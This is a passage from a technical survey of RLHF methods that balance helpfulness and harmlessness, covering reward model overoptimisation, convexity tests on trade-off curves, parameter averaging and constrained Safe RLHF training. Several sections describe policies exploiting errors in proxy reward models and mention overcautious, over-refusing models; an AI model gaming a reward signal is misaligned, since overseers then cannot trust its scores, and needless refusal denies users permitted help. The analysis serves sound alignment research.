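Gao and colleagues' formulas apply to a single reward model. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) studied rewards made up of several parts. Each part is a useful guide to quality only up to some score, and they found that the correlation between the parts strongly affects where these limits lie. A limit found by training for helpfulness alone may therefore be wrong once harmlessness is added.

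In the Gaussian illustration, how far the scores can rise within a KL limit depends on the correlation ρ between them. A model trained on one score gains 1 on it at a KL of 0.5, while an equally weighted model needs a KL of 1/(1 + ρ) to gain 1 on both. That is 0.67 when ρ is 0.5 and 2.9 when ρ is −0.65. At a KL where one end of the sweep is already over-optimised, the middle may still have room to improve, so models compared at equal KL don't necessarily have equally inflated scores.

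Moskovitz and colleagues respond by letting the weights change during training so that no score exceeds its limit. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), which applies the method to one reward model, finds the limit by training policies without a KL penalty and comparing their scores with a gold model's. It repeats this several times and keeps the most cautious result. A developer with two rewards would need such a gold model for each. Moskovitz and colleagues' 2023 experiments used several rule-based rewards, so they leave open how the limits behave for helpfulness and harmlessness.

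### Pooling harmful and benign prompts

Most sweeps average scores over many prompts, and the mix of prompts can determine whether a curve bends outward or inward. Suppose the end models score (4, 0) and (0, 4) on every kind of prompt, while the middle model scores (3, 3) on benign prompts and (1, 1) on harmful ones. If 70% of the prompts are benign, the middle model averages (2.4, 2.4), which is above the midpoint of the straight line between the end models, (2, 2), so the curve bends outward. If only 30% are benign, the middle model averages (1.6, 1.6), which is below that midpoint, so the curve bends inward.

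Pooling also means that reward models score prompts unlike those they were trained on. In the Anthropic data, the helpfulness comparisons came from people who wanted help, and the harmlessness comparisons from people who were trying to provoke harm. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness comparisons has no examples in which refusing was the better choice, and one trained only on the harmlessness comparisons has few in which refusing was a failure. The below-chance accuracies show how badly such reward models can do on the other kind of prompt. A sweep that uses two separately trained reward models and averages each one's scores over all prompts includes these mistakes on both axes.

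Measuring helpfulness only on benign prompts and harmlessness only on harmful ones avoids this, but any remaining trade-off then comes from the model's failure to tell the two kinds apart. A model that helps with every benign request and refuses every harmful one gets a perfect score on both axes. If both are instead measured on all the prompts, and half of those are harmful, the same model gets only half the available helpfulness because it refuses half the requests. It could gain more only by complying with harmful requests, so the pooled chart shows a trade-off even for a model that never confuses the two.

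The mix of prompts also affects training. The objective is an average over prompts, so a larger share of benign prompts gives more weight to doing well on them. Bai and colleagues partly corrected their overcautious policies by raising the share of helpfulness prompts. Two sweeps with the same reward weights but different prompt mixes can therefore trace different curves.

### Whether a larger reward model is a good enough gold standard

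In their best-of-four experiment, Takakura and colleagues trained against reward models with 4 billion parameters, then evaluated the results on 1,000 validation prompts using reward models based on a 32-billion-parameter model. Scores from these larger models show the shape of a curve more reliably than scores from the reward models used in training.

Their target KL was also only 0.1. If scores are normally distributed, a KL of K can raise the average reward by at most σ√(2K), which here is 0.45 standard deviations. Choosing the best of four responses gives a larger KL of 0.64, by the formula log n − (n − 1)/n. Training alone probably inflated the scores very little, which makes the front more trustworthy but less informative about sweeps that train much harder.

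In the work of Gao and of Aouad, the larger reward model supplied the labels that the proxies learned from, so its score was correct by definition. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that researchers usually make this gold model much larger than the proxy to imitate human preferences that are too complex for a network to capture fully. In a real sweep, the preferences belong to people, and the larger reward model is only another estimate of them.

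Larger reward models help, as both the Anthropic study and Gao and colleagues found, but size doesn't make the errors of different reward models independent. Takakura and colleagues took both sets of reward models from the Qwen family, and models with similar training can overrate the same responses. Gao and colleagues list correlation between reward models as a reason their results might not carry over to real settings. Fu and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, note that combining several reward models doesn't remove the errors they share.

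Scores from a larger reward model are stronger evidence when they disagree with the proxy's scores than when they agree. If the larger model's score falls while the proxy score rises, the policy has very likely exploited the proxy. If both rise, the policy may be better, or it may be exploiting an error that the two models share. Similarly, a dent in the trade-off curve that disappears when measured with the larger model was probably due to inflated proxy scores, but one that remains could still be partly false if both models score the ends of the curve too high.

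Human raters provide a more independent check, and in the Anthropic study their Elo ratings didn't match the reward models' predictions. But raters make mistakes too. Gao and colleagues point out that raters may choose responses that only appear to do what they want, and Fu and colleagues cite evidence that training on human feedback can make wrong answers more convincing.

Checking for a dent needs far fewer human comparisons than rating a whole sweep. A developer could ask raters to compare each of three models, the two at the ends of the sweep and one in the middle, with a fixed opponent 1,000 times for helpfulness and 1,000 times for harmlessness. With 6,000 comparisons in total, the standard error of the middle model's distance from the chord's midpoint would be about 2 percentage points of win rate on each axis, so the test could detect a dent about 4 points deep.

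## Curves measured by changing reward weights or model weights

Three models are enough to test a published curve for a dent: one near each end and one in between. Call the end models A and B and the middle model M, and suppose that M's helpfulness is a fraction t of the way from A's to B's. M's height above the chord is

d = S(M) − [(1 − t)·S(A) + t·S(B)]

where S is average harmlessness. If d is negative, M lies below the chord. The test is easiest to interpret when both axes show averages over responses, because a coin flip between A and B then lands exactly on the chord.

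### How deep a dent has to be

A win rate of 0.5 on 300 prompts has a standard error of √(0.25/300), or about 0.029. If a middle model is 0.03 below the chord, the gap may therefore be due to the choice of prompts. The error in d is larger because d depends on both scores of all three models. If M is halfway along a chord with a slope of −1 and the six errors are independent, d has a standard error of √3 × 0.029, or 0.05. Reducing that to 0.015, half the size of the 0.03 gap, would take about 3,300 prompts per model. Using the same prompts for every model also reduces the error in d, since a hard prompt that lowers all the scores moves M and the chord together.

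Two training runs with identical settings but different random seeds produce different models, and testing on more prompts doesn't reduce the differences. If these differences have a standard deviation of 0.03 on each score, d has a second error of about 0.05, in addition to the one from sampling prompts. Averaging three runs at each point lowers this second error to 0.03.

A curve with 11 models contains 165 sets of three points, so anyone who searches all of them will probably find a dip by chance. Choosing the two ends and the middle in advance avoids this. A pattern along the whole curve is better evidence than one deep dip. If the true curve were straight, each of the nine inner models would be as likely to fall below the line between its neighbours as above it, and all nine would rarely fall on the same side.

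### Dropping dominated models

One model dominates another if it scores at least as high on both measures and higher on one. Some charts show only the undominated models, which can hide a dip in the curve. Suppose the models at the ends of the curve are A = (0.9, 0.4) and B = (0.2, 0.9), and the middle model is M = (0.5, 0.35). M is 0.34 below the straight line from A to B, but because A dominates M, the chart omits M and shows only that line.

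The same filter also tends to keep models that scored too high by chance. If five middle models have the same true harmlessness and each measurement has a standard error of 0.029, the highest of the five scores will be about 0.034 too high on average, which is enough to hide a 0.03 dip below the chord. Scores that are too high at the ends have the opposite effect, because they raise the chord. A chart intended to show the shape of a curve should therefore include every model in the sweep.

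### Why hypervolume doesn't measure convexity

Many papers summarise a curve by its hypervolume. With two scores, this is the area of the chart, bounded by a fixed reference point, where at least one model matches or beats every point on both scores. A larger hypervolume means the models score higher, cover a wider range or lie closer together, but it doesn't show which way the curve bends.

A curve that dips below the chord between its ends can have a larger hypervolume than one that rises above its chord, if its end models are better. For example, if two curves share the middle model (0.6, 0.6) and the first has ends at (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2), its middle model is 0.2 above the chord. If the second has ends at (0.4, 1) and (1, 0.4), its middle model is 0.2 below the chord. With (0, 0) as the reference point, the first curve has a hypervolume of 0.44 and the second has 0.68.

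Hypervolume also depends on the number of models measured. On the straight line from (0, 1) to (1, 0), five evenly spaced models have a hypervolume of 0.375, and 11 have 0.45. *ParetoHqD* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares methods by hypervolume, using 11 models for most methods but only five for two of them because of their high cost. One of those two, which trains on weighted sums of rewards, has a hypervolume of 0.378, compared with 0.753 for the paper's own method. Using fewer models lowers the weighted-sum method's hypervolume, but probably not by enough to explain such a large gap.

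### Averaging the weights of two models

A sweep over reward weights needs a training run for every point. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, proposed a cheaper way to draw the curve. They train one model for each reward, starting from the same pretrained network, and then average the two sets of parameters, θ₁ and θ₂, in different proportions. One hypothesis behind the method is that, for every reward R and every proportion λ,

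R(λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂) ≥ λR(θ₁) + (1 − λ)R(θ₂)

The right-hand side is the average score of a mixture that uses the first model with probability λ. The condition requires the averaged network to score at least as well as that mixture on both rewards, which puts it on or above the chord. This is slightly stricter than the chord test. If the two models score (1, 0) and (0, 1), an equal average of their weights that scored (0.8, 0.3) would be above the chord but would fail the condition, because the equal mixture scores 0.5 on the second reward.

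The condition holds when each reward is a concave function of the parameters along the line between the two models. For example, suppose a network has a single parameter θ and two rewards, −θ² and −(θ − 1)². The first reward is highest at θ = 0, which scores (0, −1), and the second at θ = 1, which scores (−1, 0). Averaging the two models gives θ = 0.5, which scores (−0.25, −0.25), above the chord's midpoint of (−0.5, −0.5). Rame and colleagues prove an approximate version for a family of quadratic rewards, and argue that it applies when training has not moved the parameters far. They note that averaging fails for networks trained from scratch, which don't share a starting point.

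Their language experiments used LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, after instruction tuning. In the tasks with two rewards, the averaged models lay above the chord, and their curve passed through the model they trained on an equal sum of the rewards. They also trained full sweeps over reward weights for two summarisation tasks and found similarly shaped curves. Their hypervolume is the area between the curve and an ideal point, so lower is better. Averaging did slightly worse than the sweep on news articles (0.367 versus 0.340) and slightly better on Reddit posts (1.176 versus 1.186).

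None of these curves measures a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. For summaries, one reward model scored completeness and the other scored factual accuracy. For the assistant task, both reward models assessed whether an answer was adequate, and they differed mainly in architecture and training. Answers that score well on one such reward mostly score well on the other, so a good compromise between them should be easier to find than one between complying and refusing.

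### A chord test on published numbers

Among seven later studies of helpfulness and harmlessness, *PEO* (Liu, 2025) provides the numbers for a chord test. For each of four base models, Liu used DPO to train one model for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. The training pairs came from BeaverTails, a dataset in which every response has a separate label for each goal.

The same table contains two kinds of middle model. The first averages the parameters of the two end models, following Rame and colleagues. Liu tried several proportions and kept the average that came closest to the ideal on development prompts. The second is a joint model, trained on pairs in which the preferred response was both more helpful and more harmless. The reward and cost models released with BeaverTails scored all of them on five sets of test prompts. The cost model gives lower numbers to safer responses, so the calculations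 below reverse its sign.

Four base models and five test sets allow 20 tests, but only ten have a trade-off in the expected direction. In seven of the others, the model trained for harmlessness was more helpful but less safe than the model trained for helpfulness. In the remaining three, one of the two models was better on both scores. The next table gives the ten usable cases, with distances in points of harmlessness. A minus sign means below the chord.

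| Base model | Test prompts | Harmlessness gap between the ends | Averaged model | Joint model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | Koala | 0.29 | dominated by one end | +0.07 |
| Llama 1 7B | Vicuna | 0.32 | dominated by both ends | −0.24 |
| Llama 1 7B | WizardLM | 0.47 | −0.49 | +0.06 |
| Llama 1 7B | Anthropic HH | 4.57 | −2.53 | −0.11 |
| Llama 1 7B | AlpacaEval | 0.31 | dominated by both ends | +0.23 |
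| Llama 3 8B | Koala | 0.10 | −0.08 | +0.13 |
| Llama 3 8B | WizardLM | 0.30 | −0.19 | −0.05 |
| Llama 3 8B | Anthropic HH | 3.09 | −0.65 | −0.05 |
| Llama 3 8B | AlpacaEval | 0.12 | −0.17 | −0.03 |
| Gemma 2B | Anthropic HH | 0.74 | −0.30 | −0.15 |

The averaged model does worse than the chord in all ten cases. Three cases have no distance because the averaged model is less helpful than either end of the chord, so no point on the chord lies directly above it. The joint model is above the chord in four cases and below it in six, by at most 0.24.

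Most of these distances are too small to interpret. Liu reports no standard errors. If scores varied between prompts with a standard deviation of 4 and a test set had 200 prompts, the largest dent, 2.53, would have a standard error of about 0.8 and would be the only distance in the table more than twice its error. The ten cases are also not fully independent, because they come from three averaged models and three joint models, each tested on several sets of prompts.

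The Anthropic prompts are the most informative, since many of them are harmful requests and the end models differ most on them. For Llama 1, the averaged model scored 4.11 for helpfulness and 9.55 for harmlessness. Choosing between the two end models at random, in proportions that give the same helpfulness, would score 12.08 for harmlessness, which is much better than averaging their parameters.

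This contradicts the condition that Rame and colleagues found to hold for other rewards. One possible reason is that averaging weakens both kinds of training. If Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the changes that each kind of training made to the reference model's parameters, an equal average applies half of each. The model may not start refusing until most of Δ₂ is applied, in which case half of Δ₂ produces much less than half the gain in harmlessness. The averaged model may also have stayed closer to the reference model than the models at either end of the curve did, which can produce a false dent, much as a fixed β can. Liu gives no KL divergences in the main results, so this remains a guess.

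Some of the seven reversed cases differ from this pattern. With Mistral 7B, the averaged model was beyond the chord on three test sets, by as much as 0.85 on Koala. But in a reversed case, the helpfulness model is safer and the harmlessness model is more helpful, so the chord between them doesn't represent the intended trade-off. Such reversals suggest that DPO barely moved those models in the direction their labels indicate.

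One of the end models dominates the averaged model in six of the ten cases, including three for which the table gives a distance. A chart of only undominated models would have hidden much of the problem, because it would have omitted those six averaged models and shown each of their curves as a straight line between two points.

### Curves that their authors call convex

Zhong and colleagues provide the best evidence of a curve that bends outward. They tested Panacea, their single network that takes the score weights as an input, on BeaverTails with two 7-billion-parameter Llama models. They evaluated it at 11 weights, in steps of 0.1, using reward models to score helpfulness and harmlessness. They describe the curves as smooth and convex. On Llama 2, they report a convex curve with each of three seeds, so a single lucky run can't explain the shape.

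The smoothness of one of these curves is weaker evidence than it seems, because all 11 points come from the same network and a lucky or unlucky training run moves them together. Zhong and colleagues also trained 11 separate Llama 1 models, one for each weight, and found that their single network gave a better and smoother curve. They suggest that training for one balance of goals helps the network with the others. Variation between training runs could explain why the separate models gave a rougher curve, since each point came from a different run.

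The shape also changed during training. According to Zhong and colleagues, the network learned harmlessness quickly, then improved in helpfulness, and only later produced a broad convex curve with fewer dominated models. Stopping the run early could have given a different shape with the same rewards and reward weights.

A second experiment in the same study offers a more direct check on weighted sums. Zhong and colleagues trained the network with DPO, once with a weighted sum of the losses and once with the Tchebycheff rule, which can reach points inside a dent. If a dent had kept the weighted sum away from the middle, its models should have left a larger gap there. They measured the spread with two statistics, sparsity and spacing, both of which are lower for more evenly spaced models:

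| Base model | Measure | Weighted sum | Tchebycheff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | Hypervolume (higher is better) | 0.322 | 0.317 |
| Llama 1 7B | Sparsity | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Llama 1 7B | Spacing | 2.51 | 3.25 |
| Llama 2 7B | Hypervolume (higher is better) | 0.337 | 0.334 |
| Llama 2 7B | Sparsity | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| Llama 2 7B | Spacing | 3.12 | 3.71 |

The weighted sum did slightly better on hypervolume and produced the more even curve on both models. This is evidence against a large dent in the curve, though only on an unusual scale. The axes show how often the trained model, relative to the reference model, raises the probability of the preferred response more than that of the rejected one. A mixture of two models doesn't generally score the average of their accuracies on this measure, so the straight line between their points doesn't show what choosing between them at random would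 achieve.

### Gaps in the middle of a curve

When a sweep produces no models in the middle of the curve, the cause may be training rather than a dent in the curve. Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) produced such a gap and then closed it in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*. Their method, MO-ODPO, puts the desired weights in the prompt. At each step, the model writes two responses, reward models score them, and the response with the higher weighted sum of scores becomes the preferred one for a DPO update.

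Gupta and colleagues drew the reward weights for each training prompt at random and varied how often they drew extreme ones. When they favoured the extremes on Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, the model could give only helpful or only harmless responses. When they drew the weights evenly or favoured the middle, it could also balance the two. They conclude that drawing the weights in a suitable way avoids the problem without making the trade-off curve worse.

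Drawing different weights shouldn't have closed the gap if it came from a dent in the curve that weighted sums can't reach, at least with exact training. The experiment is not quite a clean test, because a single network that has learned both extremes may produce something in between at middle weights, even if that doesn't maximise the weighted sum. The DPO labels also record only which response had the higher weighted sum, not by how much, so the method doesn't exactly maximise the average weighted sum.

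Gaps also depend on the method that combines the goals. *PARM* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compares two methods that leave the language model unchanged and use one or more other models to steer its choice of each word. The earlier method, GenARM, trains a separate steering model for each goal and adds up their outputs. The paper's own method trains one steering model that takes the weights on the goals as an input. On 1,500 test prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, GenARM's points clustered and left parts of the curve empty, while the new method's points were spread more evenly. Both methods steered the same frozen model on the same prompts, so GenARM's gaps are unlikely to be a feature of the attainable set.

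A middle model's responses can show whether it offers a real compromise. Asked how to commit insurance fraud without getting caught, Lin and colleagues' model listed methods when only helpfulness counted and warned against illegal activity when only harmlessness did. At equal weights, it gave tips for avoiding trouble, starting with filing accurate, documented claims. This was a partial answer rather than a random choice between the extremes, but one example can't show how common such answers were.

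Gu and colleagues found a case in which a weighted sum missed a dent in the front of their training data. For each preference, their method picks the 100 best-matching examples from a scored dataset and fine-tunes a model on them. They compared picking the examples with the highest weighted sums to picking those closest to a chosen direction on the chart. The front of the scored examples in Anthropic's dataset was convex, so they built a subset whose front had a dent. Selecting by weighted sum yielded no examples from the dent, and the models trained on that selection had little variety.

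This follows from the classical theorem, because a dataset is a fixed set of points and a rule that ranks single examples can't mix them the way a policy can mix responses. The result is a good reason not to filter training data by a weighted sum, but it doesn't show that a language model's attainable set is non-convex. The weighted sum also gave poor variety on the original, convex dataset. Gu and colleagues explain that it treats very different examples alike when their sums are equal, so different preferences ended up with overlapping training data.

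Some of the curves in their comparison also come from badly damaged models. Gu and colleagues counted a response as collapsed if it repeated a phrase more than three times or had fewer than five words. The collapse rate was 35% for weighted-sum reinforcement learning, 31% for averaged parameters and 7% for their own method. They attribute the collapse to the weighted sum, which they say teaches models conflicting patterns, but their simpler tests suggest the data was mostly responsible. Fine-tuning on a small set of top examples gave a rate of 6.7% when a weighted sum picked them and 6.1% when the direction rule did. When a third or more of a model's answers are broken, its position on the chart is weak evidence of the best compromise available.

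### Why these curves understate the front

Every model on a chart is attainable, so apart from measurement error, the true front passes through its point or lies further out. A sweep therefore gives an inner estimate of the front, which can fall well short if the sweep covers only a narrow family of models. Averaging the weights of two models in different proportions covers a single line through a space with billions of dimensions. A network that takes the reward weights as an input covers more, but the same adapter has to work for every balance of goals.

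After averaging, Liu's main method adds further multiples of the two training changes, Δ₁ and Δ₂, to the parameters. For Llama 1 on the Anthropic prompts, the extrapolated model scored 13.59 for helpfulness and 12.67 for harmlessness. The helpful end model scored 6.31 and 7.86, and the harmless one 3.93 and 12.43. If the reward and cost models are right, the whole averaged curve between those ends lies far inside the front. But such a large jump could also come from exploiting errors in the reward and cost models, so a check with human raters is especially desirable.

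Fu, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Decoding-time Controllability*, moved curves outward without training. For each goal, they write one prompt that encourages high-scoring responses and another that encourages low-scoring ones. As the model writes, their method compares the probabilities of the next word under the two prompts, then combines the comparisons using the weight the user gives each goal. It produced a range of trade-offs from Phi-2 and from Llama-2 7B. It also moved the curves outward for models made with two earlier methods, weighted-sum training and parameter averaging.

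For Llama-2 7B trained with reinforcement learning on Anthropic's data, one row in Fu and colleagues' tables combines results from two models, each tuned for one goal and scored on that goal. The row lists 2.68 for helpfulness and 2.77 for harmlessness, both far above the untrained model's 0.47 and −0.17. No single model achieved both scores, so plotting them as one point on a curve would make the trade-off falsely appear to vanish.

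Better training could also move a weighted-sum curve outward without changing the loss. In *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) present RACO, an algorithm for handling updates in which improving one goal makes another worse. It starts from the gradient of a weighted sum of DPO losses and adds a correction that favours the goal making the least progress, limited so that no goal gets more influence than its weight allows. They prove that, under standard smoothness assumptions, any point where the algorithm settles is a critical point of the original weighted loss, where the gradient is zero. They report better trade-offs than earlier methods of the same kind on Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models. Since the weighted loss is the same, such gains would come from better optimisation and are not evidence that the old curve had a dent.

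These curves are all inner estimates, so a dent in one doesn't establish a dent in the front. Better training might raise the middle model above the chord. An outward bend isn't conclusive either, since better training might raise the ends more than the middle. For example, a middle model at (0.6, 0.6) is above the chord between measured ends at (1, 0) and (0, 1). If longer training could move the ends to (2, 0) and (0, 2), the same middle model would be far below the new chord. The chord test describes only the trained models, but a developer choosing among them can rely on it.

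### The seven studies compared

The table covers the helpfulness–harmlessness curves in all seven studies. A dash means that the detail doesn't affect the verdict.

| Study | Base models | Test prompts | Points | Scores on the axes | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues (reinforcement learning) | Llama 1 and 2, 7B | BeaverTails | 11 | Average reward | Outward, as the authors describe it |
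| Liu (averaged parameters) | Llama 1 7B, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2B | Five sets | 3 | Average reward and cost | Dented, clearly so only for Llama 1 |
| Liu (joint training) | The same | Five sets | 3 | Average reward and cost | Close to straight |
| Fu and colleagues (contrasting prompts) | Phi-2, Llama-2 7B | Anthropic HH, SafeRLHF | – | Average reward | Cannot be judged |
| Gupta and colleagues | PaLM 2 XS and XXS | Anthropic HH | 11 | Average training reward, scaled to about 0–1 | Cannot be judged |
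| Lin and colleagues | Alpaca 7B and 65B | PKU-SafeRLHF-10K | 11 | Average reward from open reward models | Cannot be judged |
| Gu and colleagues | Llama-2 7B | Anthropic HH | 11, or 5 for two baselines | Normalised average reward | Cannot be judged |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen 3, Llama 3, Gemma 3 | Safety tasks | – | – | Cannot be judged |

The shape of some curves can't be judged because the papers plot them without giving coordinates in the text. These papers discuss which method reaches further out or spaces its models more evenly, not how the curve bends. Gupta and colleagues scored their curves with the same reward models they used in training. They also had another language model, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, compare 1,000 responses, and it preferred their method to each alternative. But it saw responses only at weights of 0.8 for one reward and 0.2 for the other, in either order, so the comparison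 doesn't independently check the middle of the curve.

Gupta and colleagues report using a KL coefficient (β) of 0.01 throughout, but neither they nor Zhong and colleagues report the KL divergence of each model on their curves from its reference model. Without those values, readers can't remove the effect of a fixed β from any of these curves.

If each combination of method and base model is counted once, two curves bend outward, both from Zhong and colleagues. Liu's table has three curves that look straight and three with a dent, and only one of the dents is probably larger than its error. The shapes of Liu's curve for Mistral and the curves from the other five studies remain undetermined.

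The three dented curves come from averaging the parameters of finished models, not from training on a weighted sum of rewards. Choosing between the same end models by coin flip would have filled each dent. Liu's joint models came much closer to the straight line between the end models, but they aren't a weighted-sum sweep either, because Liu trained them only on pairs in which the two goals agreed. The outward curves do come from weighted sums, so the limited direct evidence favours the view that weighted sums can reach the middle.

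## Constrained training compared with fixed weights

A developer can also aim for the middle of the curve directly, by setting a minimum b for average harmlessness and maximising helpfulness subject to it:

maximise H(π) subject to S(π) ≥ b

An exact solution to the constrained problem can lie anywhere on a front, even inside a dent. Suppose a developer must choose one of the earlier policies, A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.4, 0.4), without randomizing among them. A minimum harmlessness of 0.4 rules out A, and C is more helpful than B, so the developer gets C.

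Reinforcement learning has no simple way to enforce such a limit, so developers usually turn it into a price. They train on the Lagrangian

L(π, λ) = H(π) + λ·(S(π) − b)

where the Lagrange multiplier λ, which is never negative, is the price of harmlessness in units of helpfulness. The algorithm improves the policy at the current λ and then measures its harmlessness. If harmlessness is below b, λ rises. If it is above b, λ falls.

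While λ is fixed, the term λ·b is constant, so the policy step maximises a weighted sum with weight 1/(1 + λ) on helpfulness. Constrained training of this kind is therefore a search over weights, and the theorem about dents applies to it too.

### What a duality gap would reveal

For each λ, the highest value of L is an upper bound on the helpfulness of any policy that meets the limit. The lowest of these bounds is the dual value. The duality gap is the dual value minus the highest helpfulness of any policy that meets the limit.

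With a minimum harmlessness of 0.4, L is 1 − 0.4λ for A, 0.6λ for B and 0.4 for C. The largest of these three values is lowest at λ = 1, where A and B both equal 0.6. The dual value is therefore 0.6, which exceeds C's helpfulness of 0.4 by a gap of 0.2. This gap is also C's horizontal distance from the chord between A and B, which passes through (0.6, 0.4). If the developer may mix A and B, a policy that uses A 60% of the time and B the rest scores (0.6, 0.4), and the gap is zero.

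The alternating algorithm switches between A and B and never settles on C. Below λ = 1 it returns A, which misses the limit by 0.4, so λ rises. Above λ = 1 it returns B, which beats the limit by 0.6, so λ falls. If λ changes in proportion to the distance from the limit, the algorithm returns A in 60% of its steps and B in 40%. The average over all the steps lies on the chord, but the last model, which the developer would release, is either A or B.

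*One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) and *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (Wachi, Tran and colleagues, 2024) both use a theorem on constrained decision processes to show that the duality gap is zero for language models. Both papers subtract a KL penalty from helpfulness and allow every distribution over responses, which makes the attainable set convex. They also assume that some policy stays strictly within the limit (the Slater condition). Wachi and colleagues note that a model that refuses anything doubtful would satisfy this condition.

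The cautious policy also sets an upper bound on the best multiplier, equal to the penalised helpfulness the policy gives up relative to the optimum, divided by its margin over the limit. If the policy gives up 1 unit and has a margin of 0.5, the best multiplier is at most 2, and the weight on helpfulness is at least one third.

A real network can't represent every distribution, so there could still be a gap between constrained training and fixed weights. *Alignment of large language models with constrained learning* (2025) bounds this gap in terms of how closely the network can approximate the policies it needs. A gap too large to be explained by training error would therefore be evidence of a dent in the trade-off curve.

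### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) brought this method to language models. The starting model, a reproduction of Alpaca-7B (an early chat model based on Meta's LLaMA-7B), gave roughly equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers. Crowdworkers checked each response against 14 categories of harm, then ranked responses to the same prompt separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They agreed with one another on 69.0% of the helpfulness rankings and 66.5% of the harmlessness rankings, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference.

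The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings, with higher costs for more harmful responses. They also trained the cost model on "safe" and "unsafe" labels, so that a cost of zero marks the boundary between the two. Rankings alone determine only the differences between scores, so without the labels there would have been no natural place to set a limit.

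After each update of the language model, the multiplier changed by the rule

ln λ_new = ln λ + α·λ·(average cost − limit)

In the first round, λ started at 1, α was 0.01 and the limit was 0. An average cost of 5 would therefore have raised λ by about 5% in one update. In the next two rounds, the researchers lowered the limit to −3.

At the start of each round, the researchers generated new responses with the latest model, had them ranked, and trained new reward and cost models. From the second round, they also attacked the model to find prompts on which it still failed. Over the three rounds, the share of responses that crowdworkers marked as harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. In human comparisons, the final model's Elo rating was 364 points above Alpaca's for helpfulness and 238 points above it for harmlessness. Such large gains on both measures show that Alpaca was well inside the front,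 but not what shape the front has.

### A limit on the average and a limit on every response

Dai and colleagues first wrote their goal as keeping the cost of every response at or below zero. They replaced this with a limit on average cost because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that every possible response is safe. But if 90% of responses have a cost of −4 and 10% have a cost of 6, the average is −3, which meets the limit used in the later rounds even though one response in ten is harmful.

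The choice of limit also matters where the curve has a dent. If every response must score at least 0.4 on harmlessness, a policy that picks A or B by coin flip violates the limit, and the best remaining policy always answers with C.

A developer can approximate this with an average by limiting the share of responses that score below 0.4. With helpfulness on one axis and the share of acceptable responses on the other, A is at (1, 0), B at (0, 1) and C at (0.4, 1). C now dominates B, and C maximises the Lagrangian whenever λ is above 0.6. Dai and colleagues reported the share of harmful responses but trained on average cost, so their objective doesn't give C this advantage.

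Some responses with middling scores are undesirable. In their attacks on the model, Dai and colleagues found answers that refused a request but supplied harmful details anyway. When asked about the ideal murder weapon, the first-round model declined and then described which weapons would suit which situations. The researchers regard such answers as an intermediate state on the way to a model that is both more helpful and more harmless.

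### The comparison with seven fixed weights

Dai and colleagues also trained models on reward − ν·cost, with ν fixed at 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100. GPT-4 compared each model's responses with Alpaca's for helpfulness and for harmlessness. Training with the two lowest and three highest weights sacrificed one goal to improve the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave more balanced models, but these were still worse than the Safe RLHF model, which lay outside the curve through the seven fixed-weight models.

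Weighted sums can't reach a point that lies in a dent in the trade-off curve, but that doesn't explain why the seven fixed-weight runs missed the Safe RLHF model's compromise. If the Safe RLHF model lies above every chord between the seven, it scores higher than all of them on some weighted sum of the two win rates. If it lies below a chord, so do the fixed-weight models that it beats on both measures, and exactly maximising a weighted sum of the win rates would never have produced those models. In either case, the fixed-weight runs failed to maximise a weighted sum of the plotted scores for some other reason. The Safe RLHF run also trains on a weighted sum, whose weights are fixed once its multiplier settles.

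The published data neither confirm nor rule out most of the other possible reasons. One is that the grid was coarse. Dai and colleagues tried only one value between ν = 0.5 and ν = 2, a range over which the weight on helpfulness falls from 0.67 to 0.33. With a small β, the grid could miss the narrow band of weights in which most of the change happens.

The changing multiplier may also have improved optimisation. A model that learns to refuse while λ is high and recovers helpfulness as λ falls could reach a better local optimum than one trained on a single objective throughout. Fixing ν at the multiplier's final value would separate this effect from the effect of the grid, but the seven weights were round numbers chosen in advance.

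The runs may also have differed in KL divergence. Safe RLHF divides its combined objective by 1 + λ and sets the penalty so that its weight is always β/2, or 0.05. The fixed-weight formula has no such division. If those runs used the ordinary penalty with the same β of 0.1, dividing their objectives by 1 + ν puts them on the same scale:

| ν | Weight on helpfulness | KL weight on the same scale |
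|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.099 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.067 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.033 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.017 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.009 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

At ν = 1 the KL weight is the same as in Safe RLHF, so a difference in the penalty can't explain why that model did worse. At ν = 5 and above, the penalty is so weak that the models could drift much further from Alpaca. Dai and colleagues don't report the KL divergences that would show whether they did.

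Such weak penalties are likely to cause over-optimisation, and Dai and colleagues describe the extreme weights as over-optimising one goal. Safe RLHF lowers its multiplier once the model meets the limit, which reduces the pressure to exploit the cost model's errors. Checking this explanation would require the training scores of all seven models as well as their win rates, but the chart includes only the win rates.

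The choice of judge could also have moved the points. GPT-4 judged harmlessness under instructions that an already safe response should also be more helpful. A curt refusal could therefore lose on harmlessness to a safe and informative answer, which favours balanced models on both axes. Wachi and colleagues add that Dai and colleagues used the same hostile prompts to measure both goals. In Wachi and colleagues' early tests, GPT-4 rated some safety-trained models as more helpful than the researchers thought they were.

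### Finding the multiplier before training

Huang and colleagues showed that a developer can calculate the best multiplier before training the model. With a KL penalty, the highest value of L at each λ is

D(λ) = β · E_x log E_y exp( [h(x, y) + λ·(s(x, y) − b)] / β )

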